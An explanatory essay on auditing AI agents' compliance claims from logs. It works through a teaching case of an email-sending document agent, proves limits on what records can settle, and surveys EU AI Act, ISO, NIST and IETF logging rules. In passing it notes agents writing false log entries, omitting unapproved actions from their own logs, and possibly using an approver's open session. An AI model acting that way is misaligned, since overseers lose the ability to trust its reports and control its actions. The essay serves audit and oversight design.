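| Subjective | Whether an email discloses identifying information | A person's judgement |
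| Future | Whether the firm will answer a client's request within 30 days | Waiting |
| Spatial | The auditor has the delivery log, but another team holds the grants | Obtaining the other log |
| Past | An email that nobody entered in the log | A second record, if one exists |

In their model, new information can change a statement from unknown to true or false, but it never reverses a statement that the log has already settled. This holds only if the log entries are true.

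### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues prove that, for a single action, the verdict on a rule π is undecidable if any field the rule needs appears in none of the surviving entries about the relevant steps. The set of needed fields, F_π, might include the recipient, the attachment hash and the approval.

The proof takes one line, because Nian and colleagues call a rule decidable only if the collection contains all of F_π.

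However, their definition seems slightly too strict. Suppose the attachment hash for one email is missing, but a complete grant log contains no grant for that recipient. The email violated P-7 whatever the file was. Garg and colleagues' logic handles this case correctly, since a rule with two requirements is false if either one fails, even if the other is unknown. An auditor who finds a gap should ask whether any value of the missing field would change the verdict. The hash would matter if alvarez had approved one file for that recipient.

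A program can easily detect a missing field, but it may accept a field that is present but useless. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) created 164 variants of three synthetic decision records, each variant with a single planted defect. Validation against the record format rejected every variant that lacked a required property and no others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were all empty. An email log with a blank recipient field could pass the same kind of check.

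### The March emails in five states

Zhao applies the verdicts to the firm's March claim. The case, which uses records invented for teaching, has five states, each with different evidence:

| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email | Verdict on the March claim from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The list of tools and the approval settings | No email to judge | Undecidable |
| B | Three matching records of tx-19 | Complied | Undecidable |
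| C | A click and a delivery for tx-23, but no grant | Violated | Contradicted |
| D | Missing fields and a lost server log for tx-31 | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| E | A fourth email in the gateway's log but not in the agent's | Undecidable | Undecidable |

In state A, the auditor has only the configuration from before the run, and can't even tell how many emails the claim covers.

In state B, the three records of tx-19 match and the token was valid when the email was sent, so this email complied. The March claim needs the same match for every other delivery, so it remains undecidable.

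In state C, the records for tx-23 include a click in the chat window but no grant. This violates P-7 and contradicts the whole claim if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved a grant. If grants can stay valid for weeks, that period could start well before March, so the auditor also needs the server's log for February.

In state D, the agent's entry for tx-31 has neither a grant number nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Alvarez may have approved this email during that hour. Zhao says that reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed even though it is absent from the records. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The server issues grants as signed tokens, so a surviving copy of the token might still settle the question.

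If the lost hour came before tx-23 left on 6 March, that hour might have included a grant for the press address, and the violation in state C would also become undecidable. Zhao's verdict on tx-23 therefore holds only if the gap came later. In a real audit, the auditor would have to check this before calling the claim contradicted.

In state E, the signature on the agent's log verifies, but the log doesn't include the fourth email in the gateway's log. The server has no grant for that email, so the agent violated P-7 if it sent the email. If a person sent it from the same account, the claim doesn't cover it.

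The evidence contradicts the March claim because of tx-23 alone. Finding the grant for tx-31 or showing that a person sent the fourth email would not change that, though either could affect the number of violations. Without tx-23, the evidence would leave the whole claim undecided.

### The premises of the model

Zhao also proves when these verdicts are justified. The proofs rest on four premises:

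1. *The audited party omits but does not invent.* The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
2. *Independent writers are accurate and outside its control.* The mail gateway and the authorization server record correctly what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
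3. *Approvals come from the account holder.* If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the holder of that account gave it.
4. *Complete means complete.* A complete record contains every event of its kind in its period.

A *world* is a possible history of March, including the records it left, that fits these premises. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only in worlds where the claim is true and "contradicted" only in worlds where the claim is false.

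The proofs limit what a sound rule may conclude but don't guarantee that it reaches a conclusion, because even a useless rule that always returns "undecidable" is sound.

### Two histories with the same records

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which contains emails a and b, each with a valid grant. At least two worlds fit this log:

- In one world, the agent sent a and b and nothing else. The claim holds.
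- In the other world, the agent also sent c without a grant, and its log omits c. The claim fails.

The log is the same in both worlds, so the rule must return the same verdict for both. Since "supported" would be wrong in the world with c and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it, the only sound verdict is "undecidable". By the same reasoning, the verdict must be "undecidable" whenever two worlds leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them. This result is Zhao's lemma, and the other limits follow from it.

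An auditor who also gets the gateway's log can tell the two worlds apart, because the gateway recorded c. That entry shows that someone sent c, but the auditor needs the complete grant log to show that c lacked a grant.

The lemma sets a higher standard than some decisions require. It does not account for how likely each world is, so a single far-fetched history is enough to rule out "supported". Auditors of company accounts accept a small risk of error, and courts decide civil cases on probabilities. A buyer may likewise sensibly trust a careful firm whose March claim is undecidable. But the firm claimed that *every* email complied, and the lemma shows that the agent's log alone cannot establish this. If the firm wants credit for probable compliance, it can make a claim about the rate of compliance instead.

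### What it takes to contradict or support "every"

One exception can contradict the claim. Suppose the records show an email that the claim covers, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it. The agent must have sent the email, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. No grant can have existed, because a complete log would contain it. The claim is therefore false in every world that fits these records, whatever happened to the other emails.

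The grant log has to be complete only because the violation is the absence of a grant. If the policy said "never email a press address", an entry showing that the agent sent tx-23 would be enough to establish a violation.

Supporting a claim is harder because the auditor has to exclude every possible violation. Zhao derives three limits, proving each by taking a world in which the claim holds and constructing a second world that has the same records but in which the claim fails. By the lemma, no sound rule can return "supported" for those records.

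Suppose an agent could send an unapproved email without changing any independent record, and leave it out of its own log. The records would then look the same whether or not it had sent one. To support the claim that the agent sent no unapproved emails in March, an auditor therefore needs evidence that rules out an unrecorded one. That evidence could come from a second log, or from a gateway that refused every unapproved email throughout March, if the auditor can show that nobody switched the rule off.

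Suppose the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file, but the independent records for one email show no approval, or omit the file. The records would look the same if nobody had approved that file, so they can't establish that someone did. This limit applies only if the policy requires such an approval, which a rule that the agent may read only folder A, for example, does not.

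Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can show that an agent's log has not been altered, but they cannot make up for missing coverage. They would all still verify if the agent had sent an email that the log omitted.

An operator can therefore avoid a "contradicted" verdict more easily than it can earn a "supported" one. If the firm loses the grant log, tx-23 no longer contradicts anything. This is the main reason it matters who bears the consequences of an undecidable verdict.

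### Why meeting the conditions is not enough

The evidence identified by the three limits is necessary for support but may not be sufficient, because a policy may have other requirements. P-7, for example, requires approval *before* sending. If the server's clock and the gateway's clock differ by ten seconds, an approval logged at 10:02:11 and a delivery logged at 10:02:15 could have happened in the opposite order. The records would then leave the verdict undecided, even if they covered every email and every argument. A missing record of withdrawn grants would cause a similar problem.

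Under Zhao's premises, the following evidence would be enough for the March claim:

- No external email from the agent can leave except through the gateway.
- The gateway's log is complete for March and contains each recipient and attachment hash.
- For each of the agent's deliveries with an attachment, the server's log shows a grant for that recipient and file. A person approved it before the delivery, and it was still in force.
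- The two clocks agree closely enough to establish the order of events.

Any email the claim covers must then be among the deliveries, and each delivery has its grant, so the claim is true in every situation consistent with these records. The requirement about routes is probably the hardest to establish, because it concerns what the agent could not do. The auditor might need a month of network settings, a list of the agent's credentials and a test of whether other routes were blocked.

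### When the premises fail

Real firms will often break at least one premise, and dropping a premise makes more worlds possible. The limits on support still hold, because a twin world that ruled out "supported" is still possible. A finding of contradiction may no longer hold, because it has to be correct in every possible world and may be wrong in one of the new ones.

| Change to the premises | Contradiction by one exception | Support for "every" |
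|---|---|---|
| The operator invents entries | Survives if an independent record shows that the agent sent the email | Needs independent records, as before |
| The gateway or the server makes errors | Becomes likely instead of certain | Becomes likely instead of certain |
| Emails can bypass the gateway | Survives | Impossible without another record |
| All the writers belong to the audited firm | No longer follows from a missing grant alone | Impossible without an outside record |
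| People share the agent's sending account | Needs a record of who sent the email | Possible if every email from the account complied |
| Other people can use the approver's account | Survives, because there is still no grant | Impossible without better proof of who approved |
| The rule concerns meaning | Needs a person's judgement | Needs a person's judgement on every email |

#### Invented entries

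Chappidi and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. In 23 cases, respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who changed information en masse to meet their targets, then reversed the changes after the audit. This is a single report and isn't specific to AI agents, but it is a reason not to assume that nobody invents entries. The Hugging Face investigation and the experiments with coding tools showed that harnesses and agents have also written false entries.

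Brandes distinguishes *conformance*, whether a record has the required form, from *fidelity*, whether it is true. A false record can pass all four of the automatic conformance checks that Brandes defines. To test fidelity, an auditor needs evidence from outside the record.

For tx-23, the agent's own entry links the email to the agent. If entries can be false, a colleague might have sent the email by hand from the agent's account and added the entry to shift the blame. The records would then leave it undecided whether the agent committed the violation, unless the gateway had recorded which program sent the email. Such a false entry seems unlikely in most firms, because operators have little reason to invent violations by their own agents. An entry that counts against its writer is therefore still good evidence, though no longer proof.

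An operator would gain little by inventing a grant number in the agent's log, because the auditor looks for the grant in the server's log, where the agent's side cannot write.

#### Independent writers that make mistakes

Small error rates matter when a claim covers many emails. Suppose alvarez and other users properly approved all 10,000 emails in a month, and the server fails to log one grant in 100,000. The chance that at least one approved email looks like a violation is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. If only one email has no logged grant, the auditor should look for signs of a logging fault before reporting a contradiction. If fifty have none, random faults at that rate are not a plausible explanation, though a longer outage could be.

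A second, independent record helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. For a disputed delivery, this could be the log on the recipient's mail server. A missing grant may have no such second record, although the approver's phone might have kept the request.

If agents can bypass a gateway, its log may omit some of their actions even when every entry is correct. Such a log can contradict the claim but cannot support it.

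#### Writers within the same firm

In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both logs count as independent under the model, but if a client accuses the whole firm, the firm becomes the audited party and all three records come from it.

If the firm may have omitted entries from its records, the claim cannot be supported without an outside record. The missing grant for tx-23 also no longer proves that tx-23 was unauthorized, because the firm could have omitted the grant. In practice, the firm would have every reason to produce a grant that cleared it, so its failure to do so is strong evidence that none exists. But a rule that must be correct in every possible case can't rely on that evidence.

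Internal control of records is common. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 82% of organisations had at least one in-house party responsible for ensuring compliance with record-keeping rules. Using an outside authorization service, or regularly depositing checkpoints of the grant log with an outsider, would bring a firm closer to the premise.

#### Shared accounts

A shared sending account makes it unclear whose email the gateway recorded, as with the fourth email in state E. The firm could avoid this by claiming that every external email with an attachment *from this account* met P-7, whoever sent it. The fourth email would then contradict the claim if the grant log is complete. But employees would also need a grant to send such emails from the account.

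A shared approver account weakens records that support a claim more than records that contradict it. If alvarez's colleagues know the password, or if the agent can use alvarez's open browser session, the grants from that account no longer show that alvarez approved the emails. But an email with no grant is still a violation.

*"You don't want rogue agents"* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside AI agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. The bank cites security risks, but if the block works, an auditor also won't have to determine whether a customer or an agent made a payment.

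#### Rules about meaning

No field in a record can settle a question about meaning, so Garg and colleagues leave such questions unknown until a person answers them. They applied their method to the 84 clauses about sending data in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the US health information law. They estimated that a program could settle every element of 17 clauses and at least 80% of the elements in another 24. People would have to settle a larger share of the elements in the remaining 43.

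A firm can make a rule about meaning checkable by adding labels. For example, it could require staff to mark confidential files and forbid the agent to send marked files outside the firm. A program can then check whether the agent sent out a marked file, but not whether it sent out a confidential one. Garg and colleagues note that a label may not accurately reflect a message's content. If staff failed to mark a confidential contract, the agent could send it outside without violating the checkable rule.

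If human reviewers judge the content instead, the claim should specify who they are and what happens when they disagree. The lemma still applies, because reviewers can judge only the emails they receive.

### How the method could be tested

Zhao's proofs show what follows from the premises, but nobody has yet measured how well auditors do with the method. Zhao suggests an experiment that starts with complete records and known violations. Researchers would then delete fields or whole records, or shorten a log and sign it again. They would count correct verdicts, correct "undecidable" answers and false findings of contradiction, and time each check.

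The false contradictions would be especially interesting, because in state D an auditor who finds an email without a grant may report one without asking whether the grant log has a gap. The experiment would also need a control group that gets the same records without Zhao's method, to show whether the method improves on ordinary auditing.

### Who should bear the cost of an undecided claim

Zhao asks whether missing information in a record should ever count as a violation, and leaves the question open. Separating the verdict from its consequences helps here. The verdict on tx-31 should remain "undecidable" because nobody knows whether alvarez approved the email, but a contract or a law can still determine who loses in such a case.

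If an auditor always resolves gaps in the records in the operator's favor, the operator benefits from keeping bad records. A firm that expects violations could keep its grant log for only a week, and in April nobody could contradict its claim about March. If the auditor always resolves gaps against the operator, the operator is also penalized for gaps it could not have prevented, such as a recipient's refusal to share a mail log. The most sensible default seems to be to decide against the party responsible for keeping the missing record, after giving that party a chance to present other evidence.

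British payment law works somewhat like this. Under regulation 75 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), when a customer denies authorising a payment, the provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free from technical faults. The provider's record that someone used the customer's card or login is "not in itself necessarily sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment. If the provider accuses the customer of fraud or gross negligence, it must supply evidence.

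An equivalent rule for the document agent would require the firm to produce the grant, and a log entry showing alvarez's account would not always be enough. The comparison is imperfect because a bank designs its own login procedure, whereas a firm may rent its agent, its harness and its authorization server from three suppliers. The firm would need contracts requiring each supplier to keep its records and hand them over.

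The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), take a different approach, through disclosure. They cover software, but only products that first reach the market or enter use after 8 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, and the injured person still has to prove the damage.

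The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help if the defendant never kept a log. The directive also requires a court to presume a defect if a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty and shows that a defect is likely. But only people can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A company would not be compensated for a contract that the document agent sent to the wrong address.

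Europe has not settled who is responsible for the actions of AI agents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules and the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. In the United States, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America tightened their rules on third-party access to accounts, then warned that customers could be liable for mistakes by AI agents (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). Customers often have the weakest records of anyone involved, so making them liable gives the companies that could keep better records little reason to do so.

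Whoever bears the consequences should be able to offer other evidence, but late explanations deserve caution. Alvarez might say in April that the approval for tx-31 was genuine. Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation. American courts that review government decisions have a similar concern and consider only the reasons the agency gave at the time. Alvarez's statement could reduce a penalty but not replace the prior grant that P-7 requires.

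A lost record should also carry a smaller penalty than a proven violation, unless the firm lost it on purpose. If the penalties are the same, a firm with a gap in its grant log faces no extra penalty for forging a grant to fill it, unless someone catches the forgery. An outside checkpoint of the grant log, taken before the dispute, would make such a forgery much harder.

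## What laws and draft standards require

Contracts and liability rules can decide who loses when a record is missing, and a law can also require somebody to keep the record. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't specify what most of those systems' logs must contain.

### Logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act

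The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A firm that rents an agent is usually the deployer.

- *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
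- *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, sets a different period.
- *Article 26* gives the deployer the same duty for the logs under its own control. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
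- *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 12 requires specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. It might argue that a log without email recipients is enough, although an auditor could not apply P-7 to it.

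The four articles also don't require a record from a second source or a comparison between two records. The words "under their control" exclude a bank's ledger, and possibly the log of an outside authorization service. A competent authority can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request under Article 21, but these provisions don't give that right to a client who received the wrong document.

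Compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't show that a person approved a given action. If staff can watch an agent and stop it, a firm might comply even though nobody approved any of the emails the agent sent. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them.

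### When an agent falls under these duties

The original date for most high-risk duties was August 2026, which many pages still give, as does Sharif's draft log format from March. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | An agent that ranks job applicants |
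| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | An agent that acts as a safety component of a medical device |

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on its use. Annex III covers certain uses in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that emails contracts or pays refunds would normally fall outside it. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

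A firm can move an agent into the high-risk class by changing its intended purpose. For example, a firm that buys a general-purpose agent and sets it to rank applicants can become the provider under Article 25. The firm would then be responsible for building the logging as well as keeping the logs.

### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that this class includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025 and does not depend on whether anyone uses the model in a high-risk system.

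A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An email sent to the wrong lawyer would rarely qualify. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, the deadline for a first report is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and 15 days for most other harm.

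This duty could produce useful evidence about the model and the chain of events, but the provider writes the report. The Act's definition also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so a provider could argue that the duty doesn't cover an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

### The European and international logging standards

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Following a draft standard does not create this presumption.

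Two logging standards are in preparation. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical basis and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. In June 2026, the international text had reached the final-draft stage and the European text was out for comment.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the earlier draft of the international standard, makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. Under its general clauses, a log entry may include an event's time, source and content. A logging component may be inside or outside the AI system, so a mail gateway would qualify, but an operator could also rely on the harness alone. Logging "can include" checking that logs are accurate and complete.

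The draft's requirements for technical documentation may help an auditor more. The documentation must, where applicable, justify the criteria for choosing which events to log and the precision of timestamps, and specify what happens if the log's memory overflows. An auditor could use this to check whether a busy hour might have left a gap in the log, or whether two clocks agree closely enough to show that an approval came before a delivery.

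CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, relies on the international standard for some of its requirements. It adds clauses on reassessing which events to log, storage and remote biometric identification. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* notes that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as its performance, from changes outside it, such as its users. This is a sensible basis for monitoring a product, but an auditor of P-7 needs a record of every email, including those sent when nothing changed.

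### What NIST has drafted

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a "zero draft" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes what developers should publish about models and datasets. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and plans to submit the result to a standards organisation as a proposal. Such documentation could help an auditor check whether a deployed model is the one the firm described, but it does not record what an agent did.

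NIST has so far mainly asked questions about agents' logs. In one consultation, summarised by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it asks how organisations can ensure that agents log actions and intent in tamper-proof, verifiable ways. Another NIST request, on the security of agents, drew more than 80 substantive comments in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026).

The July release of the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a company control centrally which agents may use which systems. But the protocol still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, as Duraphe points out in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*.

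### The IETF drafts

Documents on the IETF's website look alike but differ greatly in standing. Anyone can submit an *individual draft*, which lapses after six months unless its writer renews it. A *working-group draft* is one that an IETF group has adopted as a basis for its work, as happened with AIMS, but the group can still rewrite it. An *IETF standard* has passed review, gained broad agreement in the IETF and been published in its RFC series. The label "Intended status: Standards Track" on an individual draft means only that its writer hopes it will become a standard.

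The three main drafts on audit records are all individual drafts. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz was valid until 19 November 2026, and Sharif's log format until 29 September 2026. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is valid until 27 February 2027.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record:

- *Interaction records* cover requests, replies and approvals.
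- *Action records* cover events at the boundary where an action takes effect.
- *Delegation records* state who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- *Authorization transition records* show when a permission began, changed or ended.

A shared correlation identifier links the records. For the email example, the firm would have alvarez's request, the approval of grant g-5531 and the gateway's own entry under one identifier, plus a delegation record if a sub-agent took part. This draft comes closest to what an auditor needs, because the receiving service writes its own record. But the sample action record names only the service and the operation, "create_event", not the event's details. An email record in the same format could omit the recipient.

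The draft also allows the agent's host to record the agent's actions if the host registers the records with a transparency log. This is a weak substitute for an independent recorder, since an action that nobody submits will not appear in the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among the operators of all the roles.

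In Sato's design, a single enforcement component creates and signs all audit records, which no agent or person may suppress. After each new entry, the component checks its own log for inconsistencies, such as a change of state without a declared intention. This check could reveal an internal error, but not an action that bypassed the component. Sato calls the component the "sole source of audit truth", but reconciliation needs a second source.

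Sato's revisions also show why a firm should be careful about building on an early draft. Version 04 filled gaps in its Merkle tree by repeating an entry's hash, so the lists (a, b, c) and (a, b, c, c) could produce the same root. A matching root therefore would not show how many entries there were. Version 05 corrected this.

### Comparing the texts on four points

| Text | Effect-setting arguments | Second writer | Check of completeness | Access for outsiders |
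|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not specified, except for some biometric data | Not required | Not required | Competent authorities, on a reasoned request |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | General clauses allow them; another clause lists required information | Allowed | Optional in the general clauses | Has a clause on third-party access |
| prEN 18229-1, May 2026 draft | Has a clause on input data for biometric systems | No separate clause | No separate clause | No separate clause |
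| NIST documentation draft | Covers models and datasets, not actions | Not applicable | Not applicable | The documentation is public |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Missing from the sample action record | Yes, the receiving service | No set procedure, but service records allow comparison | Authorised auditors, who may be external |
| Sharif | Only as a hash | Not required | Finds breaks in its own chain | Export formats, but no right of access |
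| Sato | As a hash of the action in policy decisions | No | The component checks its own log | Temporary and limited, if the operator grants it |

The 2026 Singapore Consensus states the aim more clearly than most of these texts and makes auditability one of its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It is not legally binding, though more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it.

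Compliance with the AI Act or one of the drafts would not guarantee that a buyer can tell whether a claim such as the firm's March claim is true. A buyer who wants to check such a claim should therefore put the four points in the contract.

### What a full log exposes

The records that settle disputes can also harm the people they describe. A complete log of the document agent would contain clients' names, contracts and possibly medical or financial details. It would also show everything alvarez asked for and when, which an employer could use to monitor staff. The log might also contain any password that a tool returned.

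Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the identifiers that link records across services also let those services follow a user's activity, even when the logs hold no content. An outside company could infer how large a firm's workflow is and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain of names with an opaque code when a request leaves the firm. The firm would keep the key to the code, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation to rebuild the chain.

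#### How long to keep it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it can keep what it needs for legal duties or legal claims. A firm can therefore justify keeping evidence for a realistic dispute, but it would struggle to justify keeping every prompt indefinitely.

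The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will often be too short. British payment rules, for example, give customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment. A firm that kept its refund agent's log for only six months would have deleted it by then. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, which would still be a month too short in this case.

It seems best to set a different retention period for each kind of record. The firm could delete full prompts after a few months but keep grants, recipients, amounts and attachment hashes until the time for a claim has passed. If a dispute arises, the firm should suspend deletion of the relevant records. It should fix the retention periods in advance and log each deletion, so that nobody can present the loss of damaging records as routine deletion.

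#### Who may read it

The people who run the agent need enough of the log to fix faults, but they rarely need every client's documents. An auditor of P-7 needs the recipients, hashes and grants, and can ask for the text of a particular email if a question arises. Sato's draft limits an external auditor's access by time and scope, which protects privacy, but the operator decides whether to allow that access. Parties who may later have a dispute should agree on access beforehand. The firm should also log who reads the log, preferably in a system those readers cannot edit.

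#### What hashing and encryption can solve

Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in audit records, which store hashes of them instead. If a lawyer still has a copy of an attachment, an auditor can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash, even if the firm has deleted its own copy. Auditors can also reconcile two logs without revealing an address if both logs hash it in the same way.

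But a hash supports only this kind of comparison. An auditor cannot tell from a hashed address whether the recipient was outside the firm, and so whether P-7 applied. A separate field marked "external" would help if the gateway, rather than the agent, filled it in.

Hashes of short or predictable data also protect privacy poorly. An ordinary computer can hash millions of short texts per second, so someone with a list of 10,000 client addresses could find the matching one almost immediately. Adding a long random value to each address before hashing prevents this as long as the value stays secret. The auditor then needs that value to check the hash, and if the firm loses it, the hash is useless as evidence.

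Encryption keeps the full content available to selected readers. The firm could encrypt each email's record with a separate key, give an auditor only the keys for March, and destroy a record's key when that record has to be erased. But encryption cannot stop an authorised reader from copying what they read. It also does not hide everything, because registering even a bare hash in a transparency log reveals that an interaction took place at about that time, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out.
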